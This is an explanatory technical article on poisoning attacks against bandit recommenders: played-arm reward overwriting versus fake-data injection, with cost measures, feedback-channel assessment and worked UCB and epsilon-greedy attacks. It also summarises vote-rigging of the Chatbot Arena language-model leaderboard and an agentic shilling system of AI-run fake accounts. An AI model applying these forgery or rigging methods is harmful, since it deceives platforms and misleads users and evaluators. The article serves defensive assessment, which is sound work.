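# Attacks on bandit learners: changing the played arm's reward versus fabricating feedback for any arm

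## How a bandit learner uses feedback, and what counts as a successful attack

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, or arms, whose rewards are uncertain. After each choice, it receives a numerical reward for that arm and uses it to improve later choices. The name refers to a gambler in front of a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. News sites, advertising networks and recommender systems use such programs, with articles, advertisements or films as the arms and clicks or ratings as the rewards.

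A bandit learner cannot check on its own whether a reward is genuine, so anyone who can falsify rewards can influence which arm it picks. Most published attacks assume an adversary who changes the reward of the arm the learner has just played. A fake user on a rating site can instead submit feedback on any item, whether or not the site recommended it. What either attacker can achieve depends on how the learner uses feedback to choose its next arm.

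### Arms, rounds and regret

The standard model is the stochastic bandit, which has K arms and a horizon of T rounds. Each arm i has a fixed reward distribution with mean μ_i, which the learner does not initially know. In round t, the learner plays one arm, a_t, and the environment draws a reward from that arm's distribution, independently of earlier rounds. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

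The site learns nothing about the headlines it did not show, because nobody could click on them. Slivkins calls this bandit feedback and contrasts it with an investor who buys one stock each morning but can read every stock's closing price in the evening. The investor can compare all his options without trying them. A bandit learner that always plays arm 1 will never discover that arm 2 is better, so it has to spend some rounds on exploration. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) therefore treats collecting informative data and earning high reward as competing goals. Under bandit feedback, an arm gains an honest record, meaning one (arm, reward) pair, only when the learner plays it, whereas a fabricated record can be added for any arm, played or not.

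Researchers score a learner by its regret, the shortfall against always playing the best arm. Write μ* for the highest mean, Δ_i = μ* − μ_i for the gap of arm i, and N_i(T) for the number of times the learner plays arm i. Then

R(T) = T·μ* − Σ_t μ_{a_t} = Σ_i Δ_i · N_i(T).

The right-hand form, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses, adds an arm's gap to the regret each time that arm is played. A good learner therefore keeps N_i(T) small for every arm with a sizeable gap. Slivkins shows that the best-known rules play an arm with gap Δ at most on the order of log T/Δ² times, so regret grows only logarithmically with the horizon. This also helps an attacker, because once he has made a mediocre arm look best, the learner stops playing the others on its own.

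### How UCB chooses

UCB (for "upper confidence bound") adds an allowance for ignorance to each arm's average. It plays every arm once, and from then on plays the arm with the highest index

μ̂_i + 3σ√(log t / N_i),

where μ̂_i is the average of the rewards on record for arm i, N_i is the number of those records, and log is the natural logarithm. The parameter σ describes how widely single rewards scatter around their mean. Formally the rewards are "σ²-sub-Gaussian": roughly, large deviations are no likelier than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

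The second term is the exploration bonus. It shrinks as records for the arm accumulate and grows slowly with t, so the learner eventually plays a neglected arm again. The learner can therefore choose an arm because its average is high or because it has hardly been tried.

The constant 3 comes from a family of rules that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) analysed in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. For sub-Gaussian rewards, their bonus is √(2ασ² log t / N_i), where α is a free parameter. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) sets α = 4.5, which gives 3σ√(log t / N_i), and later work on attacks has kept this version.

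### A running example

In this example, a service recommends one of K = 10 short videos at each of T = 10⁶ visits. The reward is the share of the video that the visitor watches, a number in [0,1]. The example also assumes σ = 0.1, in effect that viewers of the same video mostly stop at about the same point. For arbitrary rewards in [0,1], Hoeffding's lemma guarantees only σ = 0.5. An attacker wants the service to show one particular video, the target arm K, and accepts a failure probability of at most δ = 0.05.

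Before round 500, the history contains 499 records. The target arm has 50 records with an average reward of 0.5, and one rival arm has 56 with an average of 0.8. The other eight arms share the remaining 393, and none has a higher average or index than this rival. For simplicity, let 0.5 and 0.8 also be the true means.

| Arm | Average | Records | Exploration bonus | UCB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
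| Target | 0.500 | 50 | 0.3 × √(6.215/50) = 0.106 | 0.606 |
| Rival | 0.800 | 56 | 0.3 × √(6.215/56) = 0.100 | 0.900 |

UCB plays the rival because its average is higher and the two arms have nearly equal counts, which make their bonuses nearly equal. If the target had only three records, its bonus would be 0.432 and its index 0.932, and UCB would play it despite its lower average. With four records, the target's index would drop to 0.874 and UCB would play the rival again. More rounds alone would add little to the bonuses, which would rise only to 0.158 and 0.149 if both counts stayed fixed until round one million.

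With these counts, an attacker can make the target overtake this rival by lowering the rival's average below about 0.506.

### What the learner keeps

To compute the index, UCB needs two numbers per arm and the current round. It does not even need the old rewards to update the average, because

new average = (N × old average + new reward) / (N + 1).

Suppose the next visitor watches only a fifth of the rival video. The average moves from 0.8 to (56 × 0.8 + 0.2)/57 = 0.789 and the count from 56 to 57. The service may well keep a raw log, but the averages and counts alone determine the next play. Later rounds therefore don't depend on who supplied the 0.2 or whether that person ever saw the video.

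ε-greedy keeps still less. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the learner plays each arm once. After that, in round t, it picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε_t and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average. A common schedule is ε_t = min{1, cK/t} for some constant c. With c = 1 the exploration probability at round 500 is 0.02, so the target gets this round with probability 0.002 and the rival gets almost all the rest. The count plays no part in the choice; the learner needs it only to update the average. False rewards can therefore decide which arm wins the non-random rounds, while the random ones stay out of the attacker's reach.

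Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, replaces the UCB bonus with a random draw. For each arm, the learner samples a plausible value of the mean given the records so far, then plays the arm with the largest sample. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that draws from a normal distribution with mean μ̂_i and variance 1/N_i, so it also depends on each arm's average and count. More records narrow the distribution, much as they shrink the UCB bonus. In the running example, the draws have standard deviations of 0.141 for the target and 0.134 for the rival, and the target's draw exceeds the rival's about 6% of the time.

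### Two attackers

An app might recommend a restaurant to each diner and learn from the rating that comes back. A *played-arm attacker* intercepts that rating. If the diner gives the restaurant 0.9, the attacker, who sees both the restaurant and the rating, can pass on 0.4 instead. In the notation of Jun and colleagues, whose reward-change attack later work has followed, the learner receives r_t = r_t⁰ − α_t, where r_t⁰ is the genuine reward and α_t is the attacker's choice. The attacker overwrites the genuine rating, so it never reaches the learner. He may be able to do this in every round, but he can alter a restaurant's record only when the learner recommends that restaurant. Current work still uses this adversary. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), which concerns arms whose rewards depend linearly on known features, also lets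 the attacker see the action and its clean reward before he corrupts that reward.

The *any-arm attacker* registers fake accounts. He leaves the diner's 0.9 unchanged and adds records of his own, such as a 0 for a popular competitor or a 1 for the restaurant he wants to promote, even though the app recommended neither that evening. Zeng and colleagues formalise this kind of attack, called injection, in their fake data injection model. Each fabricated reward must lie in the valid range. The learner processes it like any other record, so it changes the arm's average and adds one to both the arm's count and the round counter. An overwritten reward changes only the average, since the genuine play would have added one to the count anyway. Zeng and colleagues argue that the older model overstates an attacker's access to genuine feedback and understates his choice of arms. That seems right for a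 public rating site, though the older model would better fit an insider with access to the reward pipeline.

### When an attack succeeds

Both kinds of attack usually aim to make the learner play the target arm in T − o(T) rounds while keeping the attack cost to o(T). Here o(T), or "sublinear", means any quantity that grows more slowly than the horizon T, such as log T or √T, so that its ratio to T tends to zero. The target is normally a poor arm. Jun and colleagues require only that it is not the best one, while Zeng and colleagues give it the lowest mean, as the hardest case. If the rival with mean 0.8 is the best arm in the running example, the service loses 0.3 on average each time the learner plays the target. A successful attack therefore loses it close to 300,000 over the full horizon, the equivalent of 300,000 videos watched to the end.

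The limit on how much the attacker may tamper with feedback matters because an attacker who could falsify a fixed share of all feedback indefinitely would have a much easier task. Under injection, fabricated records of the target also raise the learner's count for that arm, so Zeng and colleagues count only genuine plays of the target towards success. A stricter variant applies to learners that start from a log of past records (a warm start), where the attacker can act only before deployment. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of plays of rival arms after deployment stays within a fixed tolerance, which their main analysis sets to zero.

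All of these criteria describe growth with T, so they leave out constants that affect whether an attack is dangerous at a given horizon. For example, if the learner under attack still plays the rival arms 10,000 × log T times, that number is sublinear, but at T = 10⁶ it is about 138,000 rounds, or 14% of the total.

### Three ways to count the cost

The literature measures cost in three ways, and a comparison of two attacks can turn on which one a paper has picked.

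- **Total change to rewards**, C(T) = Σ_t |α_t|: the sum of the differences between what the environment produced and what the learner received. Jun and colleagues use this measure.
- **Number of forged records.** For injection this is N^F(T), the count of fabricated records. The natural counterpart for overwriting is the number of rounds with α_t ≠ 0.
- **Total deviation from the true mean**, C^F(T) = Σ |r^F − μ|: for each forged reward r^F, its distance from the true mean μ of the arm to which it belongs. Zeng and colleagues (2025) report it next to the count, to allow comparison with earlier work.

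Total change is measured from the genuine reward, and total deviation from the arm's true mean. If a diner rates a restaurant 0.9, the restaurant's true mean is 0.8 and the attacker changes the rating to 0.5, the change is 0.4 and the deviation is 0.3. An injected record has no genuine reward, so only the deviation is defined.

Small examples show how the measures differ. Suppose a new rival receives ten genuine rewards of exactly 0.8, and a played-arm attacker wants their average to be 0.5. The attacker can subtract 0.3 from each reward, or change three rewards to 0 and one to 0.2. Both options remove 3.0 in total, but the first changes ten rewards and the second changes four. In the running example, an any-arm attacker wants to narrow the gap of 0.300 between the two averages, which is only a small step towards taking over the learner. Adding four fabricated zeros for the rival reduces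 the gap to 0.247, while adding six fabricated perfect scores for the target reduces it to 0.246.

| Forgery | Total change | Forged records | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting: ten rewards lowered by 0.3 | 3.0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Overwriting: three rewards set to 0, one to 0.2 | 3.0 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Injection: four zeros for the rival | does not apply | 4 | 3.2 |
| Injection: six ones for the target | does not apply | 6 | 3.0 |

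The two overwriting plans change the rewards by the same total amount, although one needs two and a half times as many forgeries as the other. Among the injections, feeding the learner zeros for the rival takes fewer forgeries than feeding it perfect scores for the target, but it produces a larger total deviation, because each zero is 0.8 from the rival's true mean and each perfect score is only 0.5 from the target's.

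The measures can even disagree on whether an attack's cost is sublinear. An attacker who shifts the reward by 1/t in every round t forges a million records over a million rounds, but the total change is only about 14. If rewards are unbounded, on the other hand, a single forgery can change a reward by as much as T. When rewards lie in [0,1], a forged reward can't differ from the genuine one, or from the true mean, by more than 1, so if the number of forged records is sublinear, the other two costs are too. The reverse does not hold, so the count is the most demanding of the three measures in the running example.

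The number of records is also the easiest measure to convert into money. Zeng and colleagues (2026) count only injected records, reasoning that the expense of a fake review comes from producing the interaction, whatever score it carries. That reasoning suits an attacker who has to create accounts. It applies less well to one who already controls the reward channel, because altering one more record may take almost no effort, while a large alteration may give him away.

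## Establishing which feedback records an attacker can write

A played-arm attacker and an any-arm attacker can write different records into the learner's history. An assessor who wants to know which of them a system faces therefore has to trace how its records come about. Four questions cover most of the ground, in this order:

1. Can anyone alter genuine feedback on its way to the learner?
2. Can outsiders add feedback of their own?
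3. Can they add it for any item, or only for items that the system has shown them?
4. How many records can they add, how fast, and with what values?

The assessor needs to establish which records an attacker can write in each feedback channel, because the attacker will use whichever channel suits him. A video service, for example, may learn from viewing times, a public rating form and an old log that its engineers loaded at launch.

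### Altering genuine feedback in transit

Zeng and colleagues (2025) doubt that attackers can usually change the played arm's reward, so they argue that the played-arm model overstates an attacker's control of each round. A restaurant owner cannot edit the ratings that real diners submit, and click fraud in online advertising adds fake clicks without changing real ones. They also object to the unlimited changes that much earlier work allows, because a site that collects clicks or ratings of one to five stars would filter out or flag a value outside that range.

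This argument holds for outsiders, but Jun and colleagues consider an intruder. Their model is based on large industrial systems in which separate components choose the arm, collect the reward signal and update the learner's policy. They say an intruder could attack either the step that joins each reward to the arm that produced it or the transfer of the joined data to the component that updates the policy. At either point, the intruder sees the arm and the genuine reward for the current round and earlier ones. It would be far-fetched to assume that a restaurant owner controls every round, but it is natural to assume this of an intruder who has taken over a component that all records pass through.

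Microsoft's Personalizer, a cloud service that let developers add a bandit learner to their own applications, had such a pipeline. Microsoft stopped allowing new Personalizer resources in September 2023 and set the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. According to Microsoft's *How Personalizer works*, the application first sends the candidate items to the service in a "Rank" call. The service picks either the item the current model rates highest or another item for exploration. The application displays that item, and the operator's own system computes a reward score using the operator's business rules and returns it in a "Reward" call. The service then matches the Reward call to the Rank call and updates the model.

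A visitor's click passes through the operator's code before it becomes a reward. An attacker who can change that code fits the model of Jun and colleagues almost exactly, because he sees which item the service chose and what the visitor did, then decides what reward to send.

Personalizer put both the ranking result and the reward on an event stream before matching them. An intruder with write access to such a stream might add matching ranking and reward messages for displays that never took place. The intruder could then fabricate feedback for any arm as well as overwrite existing messages. The assessor should therefore check whether an insider can create messages or only change them.

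### Adding feedback from outside

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, observe that most recommender systems, including YouTube's, let outsiders create accounts, enter ratings and read most of other users' ratings. An attacker who can see that a rival has 56 ratings with an average of 0.8 can calculate how many ratings of zero would lower that average to a chosen level.

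*Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) assumes a less informed attacker, who knows neither the site's algorithm nor its historical data and uses only the functions open to any visitor. He notes which items the site recommends together, fits his own model to these observations, and uses it to plan his false ratings before submitting them.

People submit false feedback in practice. Zeng and colleagues (2026) cite research by He and colleagues (2022), who observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the purchase in exchange for a five-star review, and some also paid a commission. The survey *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes one study in which groups of fake reviewers tended to review the same products within a short time. In another study it describes, review manipulators behaved much like regular users but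 were easier to identify from their social features.

The effect of such feedback on a live recommender is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against nine recommendation algorithms on nine datasets, but did not attack live sites for ethical reasons. They mention an earlier team that did attack YouTube's recommender but distorted only part of its functionality.

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an existing attack on the MovieLens-1M film ratings, in which the attacker adds fake accounts to promote five randomly selected films. It measures success by the hit ratio, roughly how often a target film appears among a real user's top ten recommendations. The attack raised the hit ratio by 32% over its level without an attack on the recommendation model it was optimised for, and by 16%, 18% and 22% on three other models. An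 attacker who guesses the algorithm wrongly can therefore lose roughly a third to a half of the effect, even though he writes the same records. These percentages do not carry over to a bandit, because such recommenders infer each user's taste from the whole table of users and items instead of keeping one average per arm.

Automation may make fake accounts cheaper to run. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents in which a coordinator directs a group of fake accounts, and they tested it on datasets. The accounts use some of their ratings on popular items as camouflage. The coordinator checks the recommendations the accounts receive for signs that the site has begun to discount their ratings.

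### Any item, or only what the system has shown

Zeng and colleagues (2025) claim without qualification that a fake user can submit feedback on any arm. This is true of an open rating form, since anyone can look up a restaurant by name and rate it, but the assessor should still check whether the learner uses those ratings. A site might train its bandit only on clicks on recommended restaurants and show star ratings just for information. Fake ratings could then still influence diners, but they would not enter the learner's history as records.

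Imported logs are just as open to attackers, and easier to overlook. In the warm-start attack of Zeng and colleagues (2026), the attacker can add records for any arm to the log and needs no access to the live system. A service with strict rules for live feedback is therefore still exposed if its engineers initialize the learner with ratings collected years earlier through an open form.

A warm start can also happen without an imported log. Personalizer had an "apprentice mode" in which, according to Microsoft, the model learned by observing the existing application. Every Rank call in that mode returned the application's default choice, so a fake visitor could presumably leave feedback only on that choice.

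Some sites accept ratings only from verified buyers. An attacker can still fabricate feedback for any arm there, but he has to pay for each record, and the price differs between arms. Suppose a product sells for $20, costs $6 to make and carries a platform fee of $3, and a reviewer charges $5 (all four numbers are invented). A seller who wants a five-star review of his own product refunds the reviewer's $20 and receives $17 from the platform, so the review costs him $14, including the product and the reviewer's fee. A one-star review of a rival's product at the same price costs him $25, and the rival makes a sale. A purchase requirement may therefore push attackers towards promoting their own products. Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure attack cost by counting forged records, which leaves out this difference because every record counts the same whichever arm it concerns.

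### Matching feedback to recorded displays

The claim that an attacker can fabricate feedback for any arm fails where the system counts only rewards that match a display it has recorded. Personalizer tied rewards to displays this way. In Microsoft's *Personalizer Client v1.1-preview.2*, each Rank call returns an event identifier and the single action that the application should display and report the reward for.

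In Microsoft's *Personalizer API*, the application authenticates with a subscription key and posts the reward, a single number between −1 and 1, to an address that contains the event identifier. The message does not name an arm, because the identifier already determines it. The application can also make a call to confirm that it displayed the item and that the service should expect a reward.

A fake visitor to an application of this kind has no subscription key. He can only behave falsely in front of the items that appear and let the application report what he did. In his own visits, he decides the reward of the arm that the learner has just played. He is therefore a played-arm attacker whose control is confined to the rounds that he generates himself. (On a page that shows a ranked list, he could react to several arms at once.)

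In the running example, this attacker at first has almost no chance to promote the target directly by giving it perfect scores. With 50 records, the target's UCB index cannot rise above 0.658 before round one million, so UCB will not show the target again while the rival's average stays near 0.8. ε-greedy with c = 1 would show it only in random rounds, about eight times between round 500 and round one million, and many of those displays would go to genuine visitors.

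A fake visitor can still easily lower the index of the arm on display. UCB shows the rival to every visitor, and a fake visitor who closes the video at once records a reward of zero. If we ignore the other eight arms, thirty such visits in a row lower the rival's index to 0.602, just below the target's 0.606. An any-arm attacker who used only zeros for this rival would also need thirty, so having to match feedback to the displayed arm requires no extra visits at this step. The fake visitor does depend on other traffic, however. If one genuine visitor who watches 80% of the video arrives for each fake one, the attack needs 49 fake visits.

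### Votes on pairs that the platform picks

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, offers a larger test of what outsiders can achieve when the platform chooses what they see. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models that the platform samples at random, and votes for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated dishonest voting on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models, to avoid contaminating the real records.

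The live site had more than 190 models, so each appeared in about 1% of the comparisons. An attacker who votes dishonestly only when his own model appears gains nothing from nearly all his visits. Min and colleagues cite an estimate by Huang and colleagues (2025) that he needs more than 10,000 votes to raise a low-ranked model one place, and more than 20,000 to do the same for a high-ranked one.

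The attacker does better if he rigs his vote on every pair, including pairs without the target model. The Arena computes its ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score and bases the probability that one beats another on the difference between their scores. The platform fits the scores jointly to all the votes, so a vote on one pair can also shift the rating of a model outside that pair. In one strategy that Min and colleagues tested, the attacker picks, for each pair, the vote that most improves the target's score relative to the model one place above it. In another, he sees only the public ratings and approximates the effect of each vote. With 20,000 rigged votes, and when the attacker always knew which models he was judging, both strategies raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with about four when he voted only on pairs that included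 the target.

Min and colleagues then reduced how often the target appeared, in the extreme case to never. Even then, the two stronger strategies lifted it from 92nd place to 87th and 86th. Strategies that rigged only the target's own comparisons had none to rig, and the target either kept its rank or fell three places. When the target appeared at 90% of its normal rate, those two strategies each raised it nine places, so votes on other models alone could produce more than half of that gain.

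In this test the attacker knew the models' names, but the real Arena hides them from voters, so a real attacker would have to guess them from the answers. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it named the right one about 79% of the time. When they simulated an attacker who relied on such guesses, on a smaller leaderboard of those 25 models, the two strategies still gained five and three places on average.

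An attacker has only part of this leverage against a bandit such as UCB. UCB keeps a separate average for each arm, so a false record for one arm does not change the other averages. But the attacker can still lower an arm's average until the target overtakes it, as in the thirty fake visits above. Choosing what visitors see therefore protects a learner less than one might expect, because a learner that mostly shows its best arms keeps showing the attacker the arms whose averages the attacker needs to lower.

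### How many records, how fast and with what values

Work on fake profiles usually limits both the number of fake accounts and the number of items each can interact with. Xie and colleagues set both limits, capping fake accounts at a fixed proportion of the real ones. On a site with 10,000 real users, a cap of 1% and 50 items per account would allow 5,000 false records. If traffic grows in step with the user base, the number of false records allowed grows in proportion to traffic, whereas the usual criterion for a successful bandit attack requires total tampering to grow more slowly than the horizon. A site that cannot keep fake accounts below a fixed share of its users may therefore face a stronger attacker than that criterion assumes. Some of the false records will serve as camouflage, as in the system of Nguyen and colleagues, and will do little for the target.

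How quickly an attacker can write records matters as well as how many they can write. In the running example, the attacker needed 30 visits in a burst but 49 when genuine visitors arrived in between. A burst is also easier to notice, since fake reviewers tend to reveal themselves by reviewing the same products at the same time. The assessor should find out how many records a single account, payment card or internet address can produce in a day, and how often the learner takes in new data. If the learner updates once a day, sending records in a burst gives the attacker no advantage over spreading them across that day, because the day's genuine feedback arrives in the same batch.

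Platforms can also discard records after they arrive, with mixed results in the simulations by Min and colleagues. One defence discarded the next 200 votes of any user who had cast the same vote 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain of an attacker who abstained whenever his model was absent. Another dropped votes for a model whose opponent, based on past ratings, had more than a 70% chance of winning, but an attacker who rigged every vote still gained six or seven places. An assessor should not deduct much from the attacker's budget for a filter unless someone has tested it against an attacker who adapts.

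The range of permitted values limits how far each record can move an average. Personalizer accepted any reward between −1 and 1. Even if an operator's scoring rules produced only rewards between 0 and 1, a forger with access to the Reward call could send −1, which would pull an average down further than any genuine record.

Some channels accept only favourable feedback. Xie and colleagues study systems that record a purchase or a view as a 1 and treat everything else as unknown, so a fake account can favour an item but cannot lower its score. To suppress an item, an attacker needs a channel that records poor scores or a lack of response. A bandit that learns from clicks usually has such a channel, because it counts a display without a click as a zero. Personalizer let operators set a waiting time and a default reward, so even a visitor who did nothing presumably left a record.

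The table below gives the attacker model for each type of channel. A system with several channels is exposed to the attackers in all the corresponding rows.

| Feedback channel | Records an attacker can write | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reward pipeline, where an intruder can change messages | The reward of the arm just played, potentially in every round | Played-arm attacker |
| Internal reward pipeline, where an intruder can also create messages | Any record, genuine or new | Any-arm attacker who can also overwrite |
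| Open rating form that feeds the learner | New records for any arm, within the rating scale | Any-arm attacker |
| Log that engineers import before launch | New records for any arm that the log covers | Any-arm attacker who acts only before deployment |
| Ratings from verified buyers | New records for any arm that he pays to buy | Any-arm attacker with a price per record |
| Clicks or ratings that must match a recorded display | The reward of the arm on display, in his own visits only | Played-arm attacker confined to his own rounds |
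| Votes on pairs that the platform picks | The result of the comparison on display, in his own visits only | As in the row above, but a joint rating model can spread the effect to other arms |

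## Estimating the damage when only the played arm's reward can be changed

An attacker who can change the reward of each arm as it is played can make ε-greedy or UCB play the arm he wants in almost every round, and the total change he has to make grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Jun and colleagues proved this in 2018, and much of the later work on played-arm attacks builds on their construction. The attacker again turns the genuine reward r_t⁰ into r_t⁰ − α_t, where α_t can be any size. He knows σ but not the true means, so he estimates them from the genuine rewards he sees.

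### If the attacker knew the true means

Jun and colleagues start with an attacker who does know the means, because his attack is simple and sets a standard for the others. Write L_i = max(μ_i − μ_K, 0) for the lead of rival i over the target. In this *oracle attack*, he leaves the target's rewards alone. Whenever the learner plays rival i, he subtracts

α_t = max(μ_i − μ_K + η, 0),

where η is a positive margin. In the running example, with η = 0.1, he takes 0.4 off every reward of the rival with mean 0.8, and the learner sees an arm with mean 0.4. If he treats the other rivals the same way, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target, at 0.5, is the best arm. The attacker pays only for plays of the rivals, so against a learner with logarithmic regret his total change is also of order log T.

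An attacker can reduce the total change to rewards by choosing a margin that isn't tiny, because UCB plays a rival that trails by a margin η on the order of log T/η² times. Doubling the margin therefore cuts the plays to about a quarter. For an attacker who knows the horizon T in advance, Jun and colleagues calculate that the best margin grows like √log T, which reduces the total change to the order of K√log T.

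An attacker who does not know the means could subtract the same constant A from every rival's reward. This works if A exceeds the largest lead any rival has over the target, and the total subtracted is then of order AK log T. If A is smaller, some rival still beats the target after the subtraction, and the learner settles on that rival. In the running example, A = 0.25 leaves the rival at 0.55. The attacker then subtracts 0.25 in nearly every round, close to 250,000 over the horizon, and the service still doesn't show his video. A very large A avoids this but subtracts more than necessary from rivals that were barely ahead.

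### Why the attacks lower rivals instead of raising the target

In a footnote, Jun and colleagues dismiss the alternative of raising the target arm's rewards until it looks like the best arm. A successful attack makes the learner play the target in nearly every round, so the attacker would have to raise the reward in nearly every round, and the total change would grow linearly with T.

The attacker can't escape this by stopping once the target is ahead. Suppose he raises the target's rewards from 0.5 to 0.9 for 30,000 plays and then leaves them alone. After another 10,000 plays, the genuine rewards will have lowered the target's average to 0.8, the same as the rival's. To hold the average at 0.8 over a million plays, he must add 300,000 in total, however he spreads the additions. Because rewards can't exceed 1, he can add only 0.5 to a typical reward, so he would have to change about 600,000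 of them.

A rival's lowered average does not recover in this way, because it changes only when the learner plays the rival again, and the learner avoids arms with poor averages. Each forgery also has more effect on a rival's average because the rival has far fewer records. A total change of 30 moves the average of a rival with 60 records by 0.5, but that of a target with 600,000 records by only 0.00005.

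### Attacking ε-greedy

To attack without knowing the means, the attacker needs to know how far an average may be from the truth. Jun and colleagues use the bound

β(N) = √((2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/(3δ))).

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N genuine rewards differs from the arm's mean by β(N) or more with probability at most 6δ/(π²KN²). These bounds sum to δ over all arms and all values of N, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's genuine average is ever off by that much. In the running example, β(50) is 0.076.

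Against ε-greedy, the attacker acts whenever the learner plays a rival. He subtracts just enough to bring that rival's average down to μ̂_K − 2β(N_K):

α_t = max(0, N_i·μ̂_i + r_t⁰ − (N_i + 1)(μ̂_K − 2β(N_K))),

where N_i and μ̂_i are the rival's count and average before the round. He needs β twice because the target's average may be too high at the moment by up to β(N_K) and may later drop below the true mean by as much. With this allowance the target keeps the highest average, and the learner plays it in every round in which it does not choose at random.

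The attacker cannot prevent the random rounds, but he does not need to know their schedule. In the running example with c = 1, each rival arm is played about 12 times in expectation over a million rounds. By the theorem of Jun and colleagues, the learner plays the target in all but about 170 rounds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For this kind of schedule, the total change is of order (Σ L_i) log T, plus a smaller term for noise.

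Jun and colleagues simulated the attack on two arms with normally distributed rewards, in 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each. With a lead of 0.1, σ = 0.1 and exploration probability 1/t, the learner played the worse arm in 9,994 of the first 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it.

### Attacking UCB

Against UCB, putting the rival's average below the target's is not enough, because a neglected rival's exploration bonus grows until UCB tries it again. The attacker therefore adds a further margin, Δ₀, and pushes the rival's average down to μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − Δ₀ each time the learner plays it:

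α_t = max(0, N_i·μ̂_i + r_t⁰ − (N_i + 1)(μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − Δ₀)).

He does nothing in the first K rounds or when the learner plays the target. Jun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then plays each rival at most

2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) · log T

times, provided that T ≥ 2K and δ ≤ 1/2.

After an attack, the rival's average stays at least Δ₀ below the target's, because the 2β(N_K) term allows for later random changes in the target's average. UCB returns to the rival only if the rival's bonus makes up the difference, which requires 3σ√(log t/N_i) > Δ₀. The rival must therefore have N_i < 9σ² log t/Δ₀² records.

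In the running example, with Δ₀ = 0.15 and an attacker present from the first round, each rival is played at most 57 times in a million rounds, and all nine together at most 515 times. If all nine had a mean of 0.8, the theorem would cap the total change at about 379, while the service would lose close to 300,000.

A larger Δ₀ means deeper cuts but fewer of them. If the attacker does not know the horizon, a margin of about σ keeps his cost at the order of log T. If he does know it, a margin of order σ√log T is best and costs him on the order of Kσ√log T, which matches the oracle attack up to a log log factor. (The preprint by Jun and colleagues suggested that this attack could beat the oracle, and the published version corrects the point.)

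Jun and colleagues also simulated UCB with two arms, running 100 trials of ten million rounds each. The learner played the target in all but two rounds under attack, compared with only 156 rounds without it. Since the attacker leaves the first play of each arm alone, he can have forged only one reward in those ten million rounds. The cost curves fit this pattern, with a large attack near the beginning and slow growth afterwards.

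### What one forged reward has to look like

Suppose the attacker breaks into the video service just before round 500. The target has 50 records, so 2β(N_K) is 0.151. With Δ₀ = 0.15, the attacker must lower the rival's average from 0.8 to 0.5 − 0.151 − 0.15 = 0.199.

UCB plays the rival in round 500, so the attacker can change the rival's reward in that round. The rival's 56 earlier records add up to 44.8, about 33.7 more than if they averaged 0.199. To bring the average down to 0.199 with one new record, the attacker must replace the visitor's 0.8 with about −33.5. This value is impossible for a real visitor, since the reward is the fraction of the video watched.

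If the learner accepts that number, the attacker doesn't need to act against this rival again. With 57 records, the rival's bonus can't make up a margin of 0.15 before about round 1.5 million.

An attacker who is present from the start can make smaller changes. If every genuine reward equals its arm's mean and all nine rivals have a mean of 0.8, changing each rival's second reward from 0.8 to −1.54 keeps UCB from returning to any of them within a million rounds. These changes total 21, compared with 34.3 for the single rival at round 500. But the attack requires each rival's rewards to average −0.37, and valid rewards cannot average below zero.

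The low attack cost thus depends on two conditions, the first being that the learner plays the rival. Waiting for this is not much of a handicap, because a rival that the learner is not playing takes no rounds away from the target. But the attacker can change the rival's rewards only until UCB switches to another arm, so he has to finish lowering the rival's average before then. He could not do so if he could only send zeros. The thirty zeros that let the target overtake the rival would leave the rival's average at 0.52, well above 0.199. UCB would then play another arm, and the attacker would have to wait until the rival's bonus led UCB to play it again.

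The other condition is that the attacker can change a reward by any amount, because making the whole change in one play takes a reward far outside the scale. Zeng and colleagues describe this assumption as implicit in the earlier attacks, but Jun and colleagues state it in their conclusion and add that a bounded or discrete reward scale would need new analysis. The figure of 379 therefore applies to a pipeline that would pass on a reward of −33.5. It is of little use for estimating the damage to one that rejects values below zero.

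### When the attacker does not know the algorithm

The attacks on ε-greedy and UCB each fit one learner. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, besides studying offline attacks on stored data, designed an online attack that works without this knowledge. They call it ACE, for "adaptive attack by constant estimation". The attacker keeps his own account of the genuine rewards and calculates each arm's genuine average m̂_i. When the learner plays rival i, he subtracts

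max(0, m̂_i − m̂_K + β(N_i) + β(N_K)),

which is a cautious estimate of the rival's lead. This imitates the oracle attack with estimates in place of the true means. Liu and Shroff prove that it succeeds, with a total change of order log T, against any learner that would have logarithmic regret in the absence of an attack.

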